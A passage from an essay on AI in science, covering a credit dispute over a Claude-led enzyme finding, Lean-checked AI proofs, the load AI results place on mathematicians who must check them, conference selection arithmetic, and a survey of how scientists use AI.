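CNN (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected that the result was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. The New York Times (2026), in *Did Anthropic's AI really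 make a scientific discovery on its own?*, reported Anthropic's response that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them.

The dispute is mostly about credit and how independently the AI worked. For the return curves, it matters more that the Copenhagen team may already have had the result. If so, the AI search duplicated a discovery that was about to appear anyway, and the two results should count as one discovery.

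The enzyme system's importance is also unclear, because as of early October no one knew what it does. CRISPR became a first-rate discovery only when biologists learned to edit genes with it. So far, AI has proved able to speed up the search for curious facts in a database, but finding out which of them matter still takes experiments.

### Checking and selection

Mathematics is probably the best case for AI because a computer can check a proof, usually with Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of OpenAI's 372 results came with a complete Lean certificate. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

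Lean confirms that the proof establishes the statement in the file, but a mathematician still has to confirm that this statement is the original problem. Leech and colleagues wrote that no one had yet done so for the October results. This is a much smaller obstacle than traditional refereeing, because reading one statement takes far less time than reading a proof. The rest of the checking may also get easier. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, reported in November that AI's ability to translate ordinary proofs into a form that computers can check is changing mathematics.

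Mathematicians have to check proofs that come without certificates. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon* protested against an event at Caltech in October 2026, where Anthropic and OpenAI were to give participants $2 million in AI credits to attack open problems. Its signatories argued that the companies would take the credit while mathematicians spent weeks or months checking, explaining and sometimes refuting the results without pay. The complaint is partly about fairness, but the time needed for checking also limits progress. If checking a proof takes an expert a month, 100 experts can check 1,200 a year, however many AI produces.

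Selection is a separate problem, because a correct result can still be unimportant. Suppose a conference receives 800 submissions, of which 200 deserve a place, and its referees accept 80% of the good papers and 10% of the rest. They accept 220 papers, and 73% of them are good. Now suppose submissions rise to 1,665, of which 250 are good. With the same accuracy, the referees accept about 340 papers, and only 59% are good. The conference publishes more good papers than before, but its readers must read more weak ones to find them. If it has room for only 220 papers, it will publish fewer good ones than it used to.

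AI could also help select papers. STOC lets referees use language models with the authors' consent, and it made submissions public partly so that referees could do this without breaching confidentiality. It also filters submissions by requiring a video. Making a good one takes little time for authors who understand their result but is hard for those who don't, at least until AI can write a convincing script for them.

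In experimental science, no program can confirm a hypothesis the way Lean confirms a proof. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science: Early Insights*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. On average, the scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, though people sometimes misjudge how much time a tool saves them. If they worked 40 hours and spent all the saved time on more of the same research, their output would rise by about a fifth, far less than the fiftyfold acceleration in mathematics.

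About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI speeds up the early stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing. This bottleneck corresponds to the toll booth in Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison, and the survey suggests that many scientists already face it.

A longer list of hypotheses can still be useful if scientists can tell which to test first. A laboratory that can run 50 experiments a year gains nothing from 500 ideas instead of 100 if it has to choose among them at random. The longer list helps a good deal if AI can also rank the ideas well, but scientists can only find out how well it ranks them by testing some of those it puts at the bottom.
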